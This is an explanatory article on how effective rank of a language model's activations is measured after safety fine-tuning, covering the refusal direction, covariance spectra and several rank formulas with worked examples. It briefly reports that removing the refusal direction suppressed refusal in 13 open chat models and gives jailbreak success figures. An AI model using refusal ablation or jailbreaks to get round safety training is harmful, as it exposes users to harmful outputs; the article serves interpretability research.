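# Effective rank of internal representations after safety fine-tuning

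## Safety fine-tuning, activations and refusal

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and still answer benign ones. After it, the model's activations, the vectors it computes between prompt and answer, can vary mainly along one direction for harmful inputs and along many for benign ones. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) measured this most directly, in a small transformer trained on artificial data. After fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the spread in activations for harmful inputs, against 12% for benign ones. "Effective rank" is an umbrella name for formulas that turn such a spread into a number of directions.

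### Layers, token positions and activations

A decoder-only transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small open model with 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

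A layer adds to the vector at each position and does not replace it. The addition comes in two steps. Attention brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, adds something that it computes from that position alone. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector at position $i$ and layer $l$ changes like this:

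$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at a position into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and token position, so a 30-token prompt in a 16-layer model yields 480 activations, counting one per layer. Most studies of refusal take their activations from the residual stream, but Jain and colleagues took theirs from inside the MLP, after its non-linear step.

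Each prompt produces many activation vectors, and most studies use those at the last prompt token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the third word of a request cannot reflect the tenth, and only positions near the end can reflect the whole request. Chat models also wrap the request in a template, whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model computes the first token of its answer from the activation at the last of these closing tokens, and a refusal is usually apparent from that first token. Labunets describes this same position as the one that predicts the assistant's first token. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the position it uses as that of the first generated token.

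Experiments support the choice. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) deleted the closing template tokens from harmful prompts and counted refusals again. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-Instruct 8B. They then examined harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the request itself, the activations for accepted harmful requests mostly grouped with those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped with those for other accepted requests, though in Llama-2 only in the later layers. Reading activations a few tokens later can therefore change whether they group by harm or by refusal.

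The suitable token position also varies by model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B but the fifth token from the end for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Training a model to refuse

Jain and colleagues divide training into pre-training on a large body of text, instruction fine-tuning to teach the model to follow prompts, and safety fine-tuning. Each safety fine-tuning example pairs a request with a preferred response $y^p$ and often a less preferred one $y^l$. For a harmful request, the preferred response is a refusal and the other is compliance; for a benign request, Jain and colleagues reversed the two. Safety fine-tuning methods differ in what they reward. The model's loss on a response $y$ is $\ell(y)$, which is low when the model assigns that response a high probability.

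Supervised safety fine-tuning (SSFT) minimises $\ell(y^p)$, which makes the preferred response $y^p$ more probable. The model never trains on the bad response, so compliance with a harmful request becomes less likely only because refusal becomes more likely.

Jain and colleagues used a version of unlearning that minimises $\ell(y^p) - \gamma\,\ell(y^l)$. The second term directly rewards the model for making the bad response $y^l$ improbable. This term has no lower bound, since the loss on a response can grow without limit, and they set its weight $\gamma$ to 0.1 or 0.01.

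Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before safety fine-tuning. With $\ell_0$ for the loss of that copy and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, it maximises

$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\ell_0(y^p) - \ell(y^p)] - \gamma\,[\ell_0(y^l) - \ell(y^l)]\Big)$$

Each square bracket measures how much more probable a response has become since the copy was frozen. DPO therefore rewards widening the gap between the good response and the bad one, and the reward levels off as the gap grows. Unlike reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, DPO does not need a separate reward model.

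The common way to measure a model's refusal rate is crude. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method would count a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and gibberish as compliance. They therefore add a safety score based on a second model, Llama Guard 2, which labels each reply safe or unsafe. Pan and colleagues report refusal accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, along with a StrongREJECT score, which rates how harmful the reply is. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal training), the average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.65 to 0.05 and refusal accuracy reached 90%.

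In the artificial setting of Jain and colleagues, the model can refuse only by producing a special "null" token, so refusals can be counted without interpreting their phrasing. However, a high refusal rate on plain harmful inputs does not establish how well the model resists jailbreaks. At the larger of their two learning rates, all three methods produced the null token at least 99.6% of the time on the plain inputs. Under a jailbreak that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one, the model followed the instructions with 27.1% accuracy after unlearning, 31.5% after DPO and 88.1% after SSFT.

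### Round clouds and thin ones

If an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, each prompt would be a dot on a sheet of paper, and a hundred harmful prompts would form a cloud with their mean at its centre. A direction is an arrow of length one. The variance along a direction measures how much the cloud varies that way. To compute it, we draw a line through the centre in that direction, move each dot to the nearest point on the line, square its distance from the centre, and average the squares.

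A round cloud of points has the same variance in every direction, while a long thin cloud has a large variance along its length and a small one across it. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) uses a similar contrast, between a thin line and a circle, to introduce the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

The covariance matrix holds the variances along all directions at once. For activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\mu$ it is

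$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^{\top}$$

and the variance along a direction $v$ is $v^{\top} C v$. The diagonal entries of $C$ are the variances of the single coordinates, and the other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together. Take two clouds with these covariance matrices:

$$C_{\text{round}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{thin}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

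In both clouds each coordinate has variance 5, so looking at the coordinates one at a time would show no difference. But the second cloud stretches along the diagonal of the sheet, with variance 9 in that direction and only 1 across it. These two directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and 9 and 1 are its eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are the axes of the ellipse that the cloud roughly fills, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. No direction has more variance than the leading eigenvector. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that this is because the variance along any direction is a weighted sum of the eigenvalues, with weights that depend on how closely the direction lines up with each eigenvector. The leading direction holds half of the variance in the round cloud and 90% in the thin one.

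Singular values describe the same shape, starting from the data. *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) explains them geometrically. A matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. If we subtract the mean from every activation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix, one row per prompt, each eigenvalue of the covariance is the square of a singular value of this matrix, divided by the number of prompts ($\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/n$). For a hundred prompts in the thin cloud, the singular values are 30 and 10.

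Squaring the singular values changes the reported share. For the same cloud of points, the leading singular value is 75% of the sum of the singular values, while the leading eigenvalue is 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues. The wording can also mislead, because some authors, including Jain and colleagues, refer to the singular values of the covariance matrix itself, which are its eigenvalues. The two are equal because a covariance matrix never gives a negative variance, and the left and right singular vectors of such a matrix coincide, as *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) explains.

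With 2,048 coordinates instead of two, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with 2,048 axes, some of which may have zero length. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues or singular values in descending order. If it has one large value and then drops quickly, the cloud is thin, and if it falls slowly, the cloud fills many directions.

### The refusal direction

Harmful and benign prompts make two clouds, and the simplest comparison is to subtract one centre from the other. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At layer $l$ and position $i$ the refusal direction is

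$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_{i,\,\text{harmful}}^{(l)} - \mu_{i,\,\text{benign}}^{(l)}$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean activation over the prompts of that class. The arrow points from the benign centre to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

This gives one candidate vector for every layer and every closing template token. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 further prompts of each class and kept one per model, the vector that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other change in behaviour. They did this for 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and removing the chosen vector suppressed refusal of harmful requests in every one. People cite the refusal direction for its effect on refusal, but it was selected for that effect, and the same subtraction at another layer may give a vector with much less influence.

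The name "refusal direction" is also slightly inaccurate, because the formula groups prompts by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refused them. In a well-behaved model the two groupings are nearly the same. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* groups prompts by refusal instead, subtracting the mean over prompts that the model did not refuse from the mean over those that it did. Zhao and colleagues found a case where the distinction matters. They took harmless requests, appended a question such as whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the activations along one of two directions. Pushing along the harmful-minus-harmless difference at the end of the request tended to change the model's answer from "no" to "yes". Pushing along the refusal direction from the end of the prompt left the answer at "no".

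### Distance, shape and control

Three easily confused questions need separate answers: how far apart the activations for harmful and benign prompts lie, how many directions each set of activations fills, and whether those directions control refusal.

Jain and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and benign activations by taking each input's distance from the harmful mean minus its distance from the benign mean. The result should be positive for benign inputs and negative for harmful ones. Safety fine-tuning increased the separation, most in the deeper layers, and more with DPO and unlearning than with SSFT. The Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models gave similar results. These results don't show how many directions each cluster of activations occupies, because shifting a cluster changes its distance from the other without changing its covariance, while flattening it about its mean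 changes its covariance without changing the distance between the means.

Counting the directions along which a class's activations vary requires the class covariance, which is the covariance of those activations around their own mean. Pooling the classes mixes the distance between their means with the spread within each class. For example, suppose two round clouds with the same number of points each have variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are 10 apart. The pooled cloud has variance 26 along the line joining the centres and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so a single direction appears to dominate even though neither class has a dominant direction. Even when activations for harmful prompts do vary mostly along one direction, it need not be the refusal direction. Harmful prompts could differ from one another mostly in topic, and from benign prompts in something else.

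A direction's causal effect on refusal depends on how the rest of the model uses it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes how layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers then read. A direction that no later layer reads could hold most of the variance and have no effect on the answer. The only way to find out whether a direction affects refusal is to alter the activations and see whether the model still refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that geometrically distinct directions can have similar effects. It computes a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, which range from safety refusals to cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Steering the model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing what it should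 and refusing too much.

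## How effective rank is computed from a spectrum

We compute effective rank by converting a class of activations into a list of variance shares, then reducing the list to one number that counts the directions the activations fill. Papers differ in how they do both steps, so the same activations can have an effective rank below 2 in one paper and one of 34 in another.

### From activations to shares of variance

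Suppose we have $n$ prompts of one class and, for each, one activation of width $d$ (a vector of $d$ numbers), all from the same layer and token position. As in the previous section, we subtract the mean activation, stack the results as the rows of a matrix and take its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give the eigenvalues of the class covariance. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives its share of the variance:

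$$\lambda_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j} = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

For the thin cloud from the previous section, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

Jain and colleagues sum over the inputs without dividing by their number, $n$. This makes their eigenvalues larger but doesn't change the shares, because $n$ cancels. Multiplying every activation by a constant also leaves the shares unchanged, so activations that shrink to a tenth of their size in every direction keep the same effective rank. A fall in effective rank therefore shows that the distribution of activations has changed shape, but does not establish that the activations have moved closer together.

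Subtracting the mean $\mu$ is easy to forget and makes a large difference. Without it, the eigenvalues are those of $C + \mu\mu^{\top}$ instead of the covariance $C$, so the squared length of the mean counts as variance. For example, suppose a cloud of points has a total variance of 1 spread evenly over 50 directions, and its mean is at distance 3 from the origin in a direction orthogonal to all of them. With the mean subtracted, each of the 50 directions has a share of 0.02. Without the subtraction, the direction of the mean has a share of 0.9 and the other 50 have 0.002 each.

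The effect is just as visible in real models. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared base and chat versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, recording how the activation changed on each of 200 harmful requests. Averaged over the layers, 12 to 17 components held 95% of the total without centring, compared with 76 to 80 with centring. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the variety of texts that language models write, also centres its text embeddings because the direction of the mean dominates the uncentred spectrum. Some studies of refusal instead subtract the mean of the other class, which leaves the gap between the classes in the spectrum.

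### Four ways to count

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. It is of little use here because noise makes almost every singular value slightly larger than zero. The four measures below give little or no weight to tiny shares.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the normalised spectrum. On variance shares, the entropy rank is

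$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. The entropy is zero when one direction has all the variance. With $K$ equal shares it is $\ln K$, and the exponential turns this back into $K$. For unequal shares, the entropy rank is the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. It need not be a whole number.

Roy and Vetterli worked in signal processing, where some problems require adjusting parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient methods cannot lower the ordinary rank gradually because it changes only in whole numbers, but the entropy rank varies continuously. They proved that the entropy rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

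They also gave the entropy rank a more concrete meaning, using a result Campbell published in 1960. Suppose we draw $R$ independent vectors from a cloud with $M$ axes and form every product that takes one coordinate from each vector. Describing all these products exactly takes $M^R$ coefficients. As $R$ grows, a smaller number $K$ is enough to make the relative error approach zero, and $K^{1/R}$ approaches the entropy rank. The entropy rank is thus an average number of coefficients that matter per vector.

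The idea has turned up in several fields. Del Giudice (2020) reports in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, that ecologists had for decades converted entropy into an "effective number of species" in the same way, and that Cangelosi and Goriely arrived at the same measure independently in 2007.

The participation ratio replaces the logarithm with a square:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

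The participation ratio comes from physics. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* attributes it to Bell and Dean (1970). *Differential Functionalism* (2026) traces it to the study of disordered materials, where its reciprocal distinguishes a state that extends over the whole system from one that is concentrated on a few sites. Neuroscientists later adopted the ratio to measure the dimension of brain activity.

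We can compute the participation ratio without finding any eigenvalues. It is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. For the thin cloud this gives $10^2/(25+16+16+25) = 1.22$. *Differential Functionalism* also relates the ratio to the ordinary rank $r$. If the non-zero eigenvalues have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the ratio is $r/(1 + s^2/m^2)$, so it equals the rank when these eigenvalues are equal and falls as they become more uneven.

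The stable rank compares the whole with its largest part:

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

Labunets defines the stable rank as the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) divided by the squared spectral norm (the square of the largest singular value). *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) explains that it is called stable because a small perturbation of the matrix hardly changes it, whereas the ordinary rank can change a great deal. In terms of variance shares, the stable rank is the reciprocal of the largest share, so a stable rank of 1.6 means that one direction holds about 62% of the variance.

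The threshold rank is the smallest number of components that together hold a chosen share $\tau$ of the variance:

$$\min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ge \tau\Big\}$$

Nakamura sets $\tau$ to 95%, and Pan and colleagues use several values. The rule comes from principal component analysis, where researchers use it to decide how many components to keep. Del Giudice calls such cut-offs simple and often arbitrary, and mentions 80% and 90% as common choices.

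### Why three of the measures have a fixed order

On variance shares, the entropy rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank all belong to one family. The Rényi entropy of order $q$ generalises Shannon's entropy, and its exponential is again a number of directions:

$$H_q = \frac{1}{1-q}\,\ln \sum_i p_i^q, \qquad e^{H_q} = \Big(\sum_i p_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Setting $q = 2$ gives the participation ratio. As $q$ approaches 1, $H_q$ approaches the Shannon entropy, and its exponential becomes the entropy rank. As $q$ goes to infinity, the largest share, $p_1$, dominates the sum, and the exponential of $H_q$ approaches $1/p_1$, the stable rank.

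Raising shares to a power shrinks small ones much more than large ones: the square of 0.6 is 0.36, while the square of 0.01 is 0.0001. A low order therefore gives more weight to small shares, as *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) points out for a related set of measures. For any spectrum,

$$\text{stable rank} \;\le\; \text{participation ratio} \;\le\; \text{entropy rank}$$

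The first inequality holds because no share is larger than $p_1$, so $\sum p_i^2 \le p_1 \sum p_i = p_1$, and taking reciprocals gives the result. For the second, *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applying this to the shares, weighted by the shares themselves, gives $\ln \sum p_i^2 \ge \sum p_i \ln p_i$. Negating both sides and taking exponentials gives the second inequality. All three measures equal $K$ when $K$ shares are equal and the rest are zero.

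The participation ratio also cannot exceed the square of the stable rank, $1/p_1^2$, because $\sum p_i^2$ is at least $p_1^2$. A long enough tail of tiny shares can raise the entropy rank far above this limit.

The threshold rank does not belong to the family and can be smaller or larger than the other three measures. With 100 equal shares, the 95% threshold rank is 95 while the others are all 100. With one large share and a long tail, the threshold rank can be many times larger than the others.

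### A worked example

Jain and colleagues report that after safety fine-tuning the top direction held about 62% of the variance for harmful inputs and 12% for benign ones. They plot only the 15 largest values of each spectrum, so the tails in this example are invented. Let the harmful spectrum have one share of 0.62 and 38 shares of 0.01, and the benign spectrum one share of 0.12 and 88 shares of 0.01. Both add up to 1. For the harmful spectrum,

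$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{0.62} = 1.6, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{0.62^2 + 38 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{1}{0.3882} = 2.6$$

$$\text{entropy rank} = \exp\Big(0.62 \ln\tfrac{1}{0.62} + 0.38 \ln 100\Big) = e^{2.046} = 7.7$$

and the 95% threshold rank is 34, because the top share needs 33 more shares of 0.01 to reach 0.95. The last column of the table keeps the top share of 0.62 but divides the remaining 0.38 into ten shares of 0.038.

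| Measure | Harmful | Benign | Harmful, shorter tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.6 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Participation ratio | 2.6 | 43 | 2.5 |
| Entropy rank | 7.7 | 74 | 4.7 |
| 95% threshold rank | 34 | 84 | 10 |

All four measures are lower for the harmful spectrum than for the benign one, but they respond very differently to the tail. Shortening the tail leaves the stable rank unchanged and barely affects the participation ratio, but it lowers the entropy rank by two fifths and the threshold rank by more than two thirds. This is because the 38 small shares in the original harmful spectrum contribute 1% of the sum inside the participation ratio and 86% of the entropy. The threshold rank depends even more on the tail, since every share it counts after the top one is in the tail.

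The tails are invented, but the two published percentages are enough to show that the participation ratio is lower for harmful inputs. The harmful top share of 62% puts the ratio between 1.6 and 2.6, while the benign top share of 12% puts it between 8.3 and 69. The percentages do not determine which entropy rank is lower. If the remaining 38% of the harmful variance were spread evenly over the other 767 of the 768 directions in this study's activations, the entropy rank would be 24. If the benign variance were split into eight shares of 0.12 and one of 0.04, the entropy rank would be 8.7. Both spectra are extreme, but they are consistent with the published percentages.

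An entropy rank of 7.7 is an equivalent number of equally strong directions. The activations may still vary in more than eight directions, and the spectrum need not have a gap after the eighth. Del Giudice warns against reading the number as a count of filled directions, using the example of a three-dimensional ellipsoid with an entropy rank of exactly 2. The ellipsoid has one long axis and two shorter ones, all clearly above zero, so it is not a flat disc.

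Which measure is best depends on the question. Del Giudice recommends the entropy rank for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate, and considers the stable rank too insensitive for most purposes. In one of his comparisons, eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0 and eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1 and 0 both have a stable rank of 2, although the second set involves an extra direction. *BenchScope* (2026), which estimates how many separate abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures, prefers the participation ratio because overcounting is the more harmful error there. For refusal, the question is often whether one direction dominates. The stable rank measures this directly, and its insensitivity to the smaller eigenvalues matters little in that case. Supporting a claim that harmful activations have lost many of their minor directions requires the entropy rank or a threshold rank.

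### What squaring changes

So far the shares have been shares of variance, which are proportional to the squared singular values of the activations. Roy and Vetterli's definition instead divides each unsquared singular value of a matrix by the sum of the singular values and takes the entropy of the result.

If we apply this definition to the centred activation matrix, each share becomes proportional to the square root of the variance along its direction. For the harmful spectrum, the top value is then 0.787 and the other 38 are 0.1 each, so the top share drops from 62% to 17%. The entropy rank rises from 7.7 to about 32 for the harmful spectrum and from 74 to about 87 for the benign one. Without squaring, the benign rank is less than three times the harmful rank, down from nearly ten times.

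Both versions are consistent with Roy and Vetterli's definition, because the result depends on which matrix it is applied to. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so applying the unsquared definition to the covariance matrix gives 7.7 and 74 again. There are two reasons to prefer the covariance version for activations. Roy and Vetterli illustrate the measure with the covariance matrix of two strongly correlated variables, which has an ordinary rank of 2 and an effective rank slightly above 1. Their argument from Campbell's result also treats the singular values as variances, so the "number of coefficients that matter" is the entropy rank of the covariance. Still, a program that computes their formula will return 32 if it is run on the activations themselves.

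*The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* lists both the stable rank and its unsquared counterpart, the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one. On the activation matrix, the unsquared version would give 5.8 and 26 for the two spectra, instead of 1.6 and 8.3.

Jain and colleagues define an "empirical rank" as the smallest number of components whose squared singular values reach 99% of the total. For a matrix of weights or activations, this is an ordinary threshold rank. But they also apply it to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are already variances, so the criterion as they write it squares the variances unnecessarily.

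On the worked spectra, the empirical rank is 1 for harmful inputs and 87 for benign ones. Applying the 99% threshold to the variance shares instead of their squares would give 38 and 88. Squaring reduces the harmful count to 1 because the square of the largest share, 0.62, is 99.02% of the sum of squares, just above the threshold.

The count is sensitive to the tail here because the top direction's share of the sum of squares is so close to the threshold. With the shorter tail of ten shares, that share is 96% and the count rises to 9, even though the number of directions with any variance falls from 39 to 11. An empirical rank of 1 under this criterion is good evidence that one direction has much more variance than any other, but poor evidence about how much variance lies in the other directions, which is 38% in the worked example.

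### How the number of prompts limits the count

An activation matrix with $n$ rows, one per prompt, and $d$ columns has at most $\min(n, d)$ non-zero singular values. When $n < d$, centring lowers this limit to $n - 1$, because the centred rows sum to zero and the last row therefore follows from the others. With $n$ prompts, no measure of effective rank on centred activations can exceed $n - 1$, however many directions the model uses.

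*BenchScope* gives an extreme case, a table of benchmark results with 3 rows and 3,098 columns. The table's participation ratio cannot exceed 3, so a low value may reflect the small number of rows rather than a lack of variety in the results.

Studies of language models usually have fewer prompts than dimensions. Nakamura's 200 harmful requests produce vectors of width 3,584 or 4,096, so there are at most 199 directions after centring. If all 199 had equal shares, the 95% threshold rank would be 190. The centred values of 76 to 80 are well below this maximum, but much less so than a comparison with 4,096 dimensions suggests. Nakamura also reports the uncentred rank divided by the width, which is 0.0029 for Llama-3.1-8B. With 200 prompts and a width of 4,096, this ratio could not have exceeded 0.05. Nakamura maintains that 200 prompts are enough to estimate the leading directions. That may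 well be true, but the length of the tail is harder to estimate.

Too few prompts also distort counts that fall below this ceiling. Del Giudice explains that the large eigenvalues of a sample come out larger than those of the population, and the small ones smaller. The measures therefore tend to come out too low. The error is worst when the true spectrum is nearly flat, and it can be severe when the sample is no larger than the number of dimensions. Statistical corrections pull the sample eigenvalues back towards each other, and one by Ledoit and Wolf works well even with fewer observations than dimensions.

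Comparisons of harmful and benign prompts need equal numbers of each, since the class with fewer prompts will tend to have the lower effective rank for that reason alone. Even with equal numbers, the small-sample bias should lower effective rank more for the class with the flatter spectrum. Jain and colleagues used test sets of 1,000 inputs for activations of width 768, which avoids the hard ceiling but is still a small sample for that width. Their benign spectrum is the flatter one, so the bias probably makes the difference between the classes look smaller than it is. If effective rank falls substantially when recomputed with half the prompts, it still depends on the sample size.

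### Comparing values from different papers

Papers use "effective rank" for different measures. Pan and colleagues use a threshold rank. They fit a linear map $W$ that predicts each activation after safety fine-tuning from the corresponding activation before fine-tuning, then count the components of $W - I$ that exceed a threshold, where $I$ is the identity map. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, fit the same kind of map and also report its effective rank, citing Roy and Vetterli for the measure. *Differential Functionalism* uses the term for the participation ratio. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses Roy and Vetterli's symbol, "erank", for a measure based on the Rényi entropy of order 2. It uses this entropy instead of Shannon's because the logarithm in Shannon's is awkward in matrix algebra.

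No fixed factor converts one measure into another. In the worked example, the benign value is 5 times the harmful one by stable rank, 17 times by participation ratio, 10 times by entropy rank and 2.5 times by the 95% threshold. The measures can even disagree about the direction of a change, so two papers could correctly report opposite effects of the same training. Suppose that further training turned the harmful spectrum, with its one share of 0.62 and 38 shares of 0.01, into two equal shares of 0.5. The stable rank would rise from 1.6 to 2, but the participation ratio would fall from 2.6 to 2, the entropy rank from 7.7 to 2, and the 95% threshold rank from 34 to 2.

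## Which activations to measure, and what distorts the count

Two papers that use the same measure can report very different numbers because they apply it to different matrices. Studies of safety fine-tuning mainly use four matrices, and "effective rank" can refer to the rank of any of them. Training can lower the rank of one while raising the rank of another, so an effective rank means little unless we know which matrix it describes.

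### Four matrices and what their ranks count

Suppose we have $n$ harmful prompts. Let $x_i$ be the activation on prompt $i$ before safety fine-tuning and $x_i'$ the activation on the same prompt afterwards, both at the same layer and token position.

Jain and colleagues measured the class covariance, which describes one model at a time. Its effective rank counts the directions in which the activations for harmful prompts differ from one another, and it does not depend on where the benign activations lie.

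The refusal residuals also come from one model, but we subtract the benign mean, so the rows are $x_i' - \mu'_{\text{benign}}$. Labunets takes the stable rank of this matrix. The average row is the refusal direction, so the matrix contains both the gap between the classes and the spread of the harmful prompts. Its stable rank is low if the harmful prompts differ from the benign mean mostly along one direction. Subtracting the refusal direction from every row removes the gap and leaves only the spread that the class covariance describes.

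Each row of the alignment shift matrix is $x_i' - x_i$, the difference between two models' activations, and the matrix's effective rank counts the directions in which training moved the activations. Nakamura uses this matrix with a base model as the earlier model and its chat version as the later one, so the differences include the effects of all training after pre-training, not just refusal training.

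Pan and colleagues subtract the identity $I$ from the fitted map $W$ in the previous section. The fit chooses $W$ and a constant vector $b$ to minimize the average squared error between $Wx_i + b$ and $x_i'$. The effective rank of $W - I$ counts the directions in the old activations that determine how training moves them.

The fitted map and the alignment shift matrix are related. If the fit is good and $C$ is the covariance of the old activations, the covariance of the shifts is

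$$(W - I)\,C\,(W - I)^{\top}$$

The shift matrix therefore weights each input direction by how much real activations vary along it, while $W - I$ weights all input directions equally. A large singular value of $W - I$ barely affects the shift matrix if the activations hardly vary along the corresponding input direction.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose activations have 51 coordinates. Before training, the harmful activations have variance 1 in each of 50 directions, and their mean is 5 units from the benign mean along the last direction. One kind of training moves every harmful activation 5 units further from the benign mean along that last direction. Another keeps the harmful mean fixed and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 in 49 of the other 50 directions. The table gives the stable rank of each matrix.

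| Matrix | Before | After the push | After the shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class covariance | 50 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Refusal residuals | 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Alignment shift matrix | – | 1 | 49 |
| Fitted map minus identity | – | zero matrix | 49 |

The push changes activations along one dimension and leaves the harmful cloud as round as it was. The shrinking makes the cloud thin by moving activations in 49 directions. So a low-rank change from training is not evidence that the harmful activations have become low-rank, or vice versa. Only the refusal residuals have a lower rank in both cases, so they are a poor way to tell whether the push or the shrinking happened.

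The push does not appear in the fitted matrix $W$ because the constant $b$ can account for it. If we also fitted the map to benign activations that had not moved, $b$ alone could no longer account for the push, and $W - I$ would have rank 1. The choice of prompts therefore affects the map itself, as well as how accurately we can estimate it.

The map is also hard to estimate. Pan and colleagues trained on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts, and activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates. With one activation per prompt there are at most 2,600 examples, so in general many maps fit them perfectly. After centring, the training activations do not vary in at least 1,497 directions, so the data do not constrain the map there. A fitting method that favours a small $W$ would set it to zero in those directions, leaving $W - I$ with at least 1,497 singular values of 1 or more. A method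 that favours a small $W - I$ would instead set $W - I$ to zero there, adding nothing to the rank. Pan and colleagues do not state how they solved the fit, and the threshold rank could depend heavily on it.

### Why uncentred matrices look low-rank

The previous section showed that leaving the mean in a matrix can make one direction dominate. We can calculate exactly how much this affects the stable rank of the refusal residuals.

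Let $r$ be the refusal direction and $e_i$ the difference between the $i$-th harmful activation and the harmful mean. Each refusal residual is then $r + e_i$. Let $s^2$ be the average of $\|e_i\|^2$, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the harmful activations' covariance matrix.

The numerator of the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values, equals the total squared length of the rows. Because the $e_i$ add up to zero, the cross terms between $r$ and the $e_i$ cancel, and the total is

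$$\sum_i \|r + e_i\|^2 = n\|r\|^2 + n s^2$$

The largest squared singular value is the most that any single direction can capture of this total. The direction of $r$ captures at least $n\|r\|^2$, so the largest squared singular value cannot be smaller than that. Dividing gives

$$\text{stable rank} \;\le\; \frac{n\|r\|^2 + n s^2}{n\|r\|^2} = 1 + \frac{s^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

After the push in the table, the refusal direction has length 10 and the mean squared spread is 50, so the bound is $1 + 50/100 = 1.5$. The formula does not include the number of directions that the spread fills, so the bound would still be 1.5 if the same spread filled 1,000 directions instead of 50.

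The participation ratio cannot exceed the square of the stable rank, so here it is at most 2.25. The other two measures have no such ceiling, but the mean lowers them too. If the spread is divided evenly among 50 directions, the entropy rank is 50 with centring and 7.0 without it, and the 95% threshold rank is 48 with centring and 44 without it. If the squared length of the mean is at least 19 times the spread, the mean's direction holds at least 95% of the total, so the 95% threshold rank is 1.

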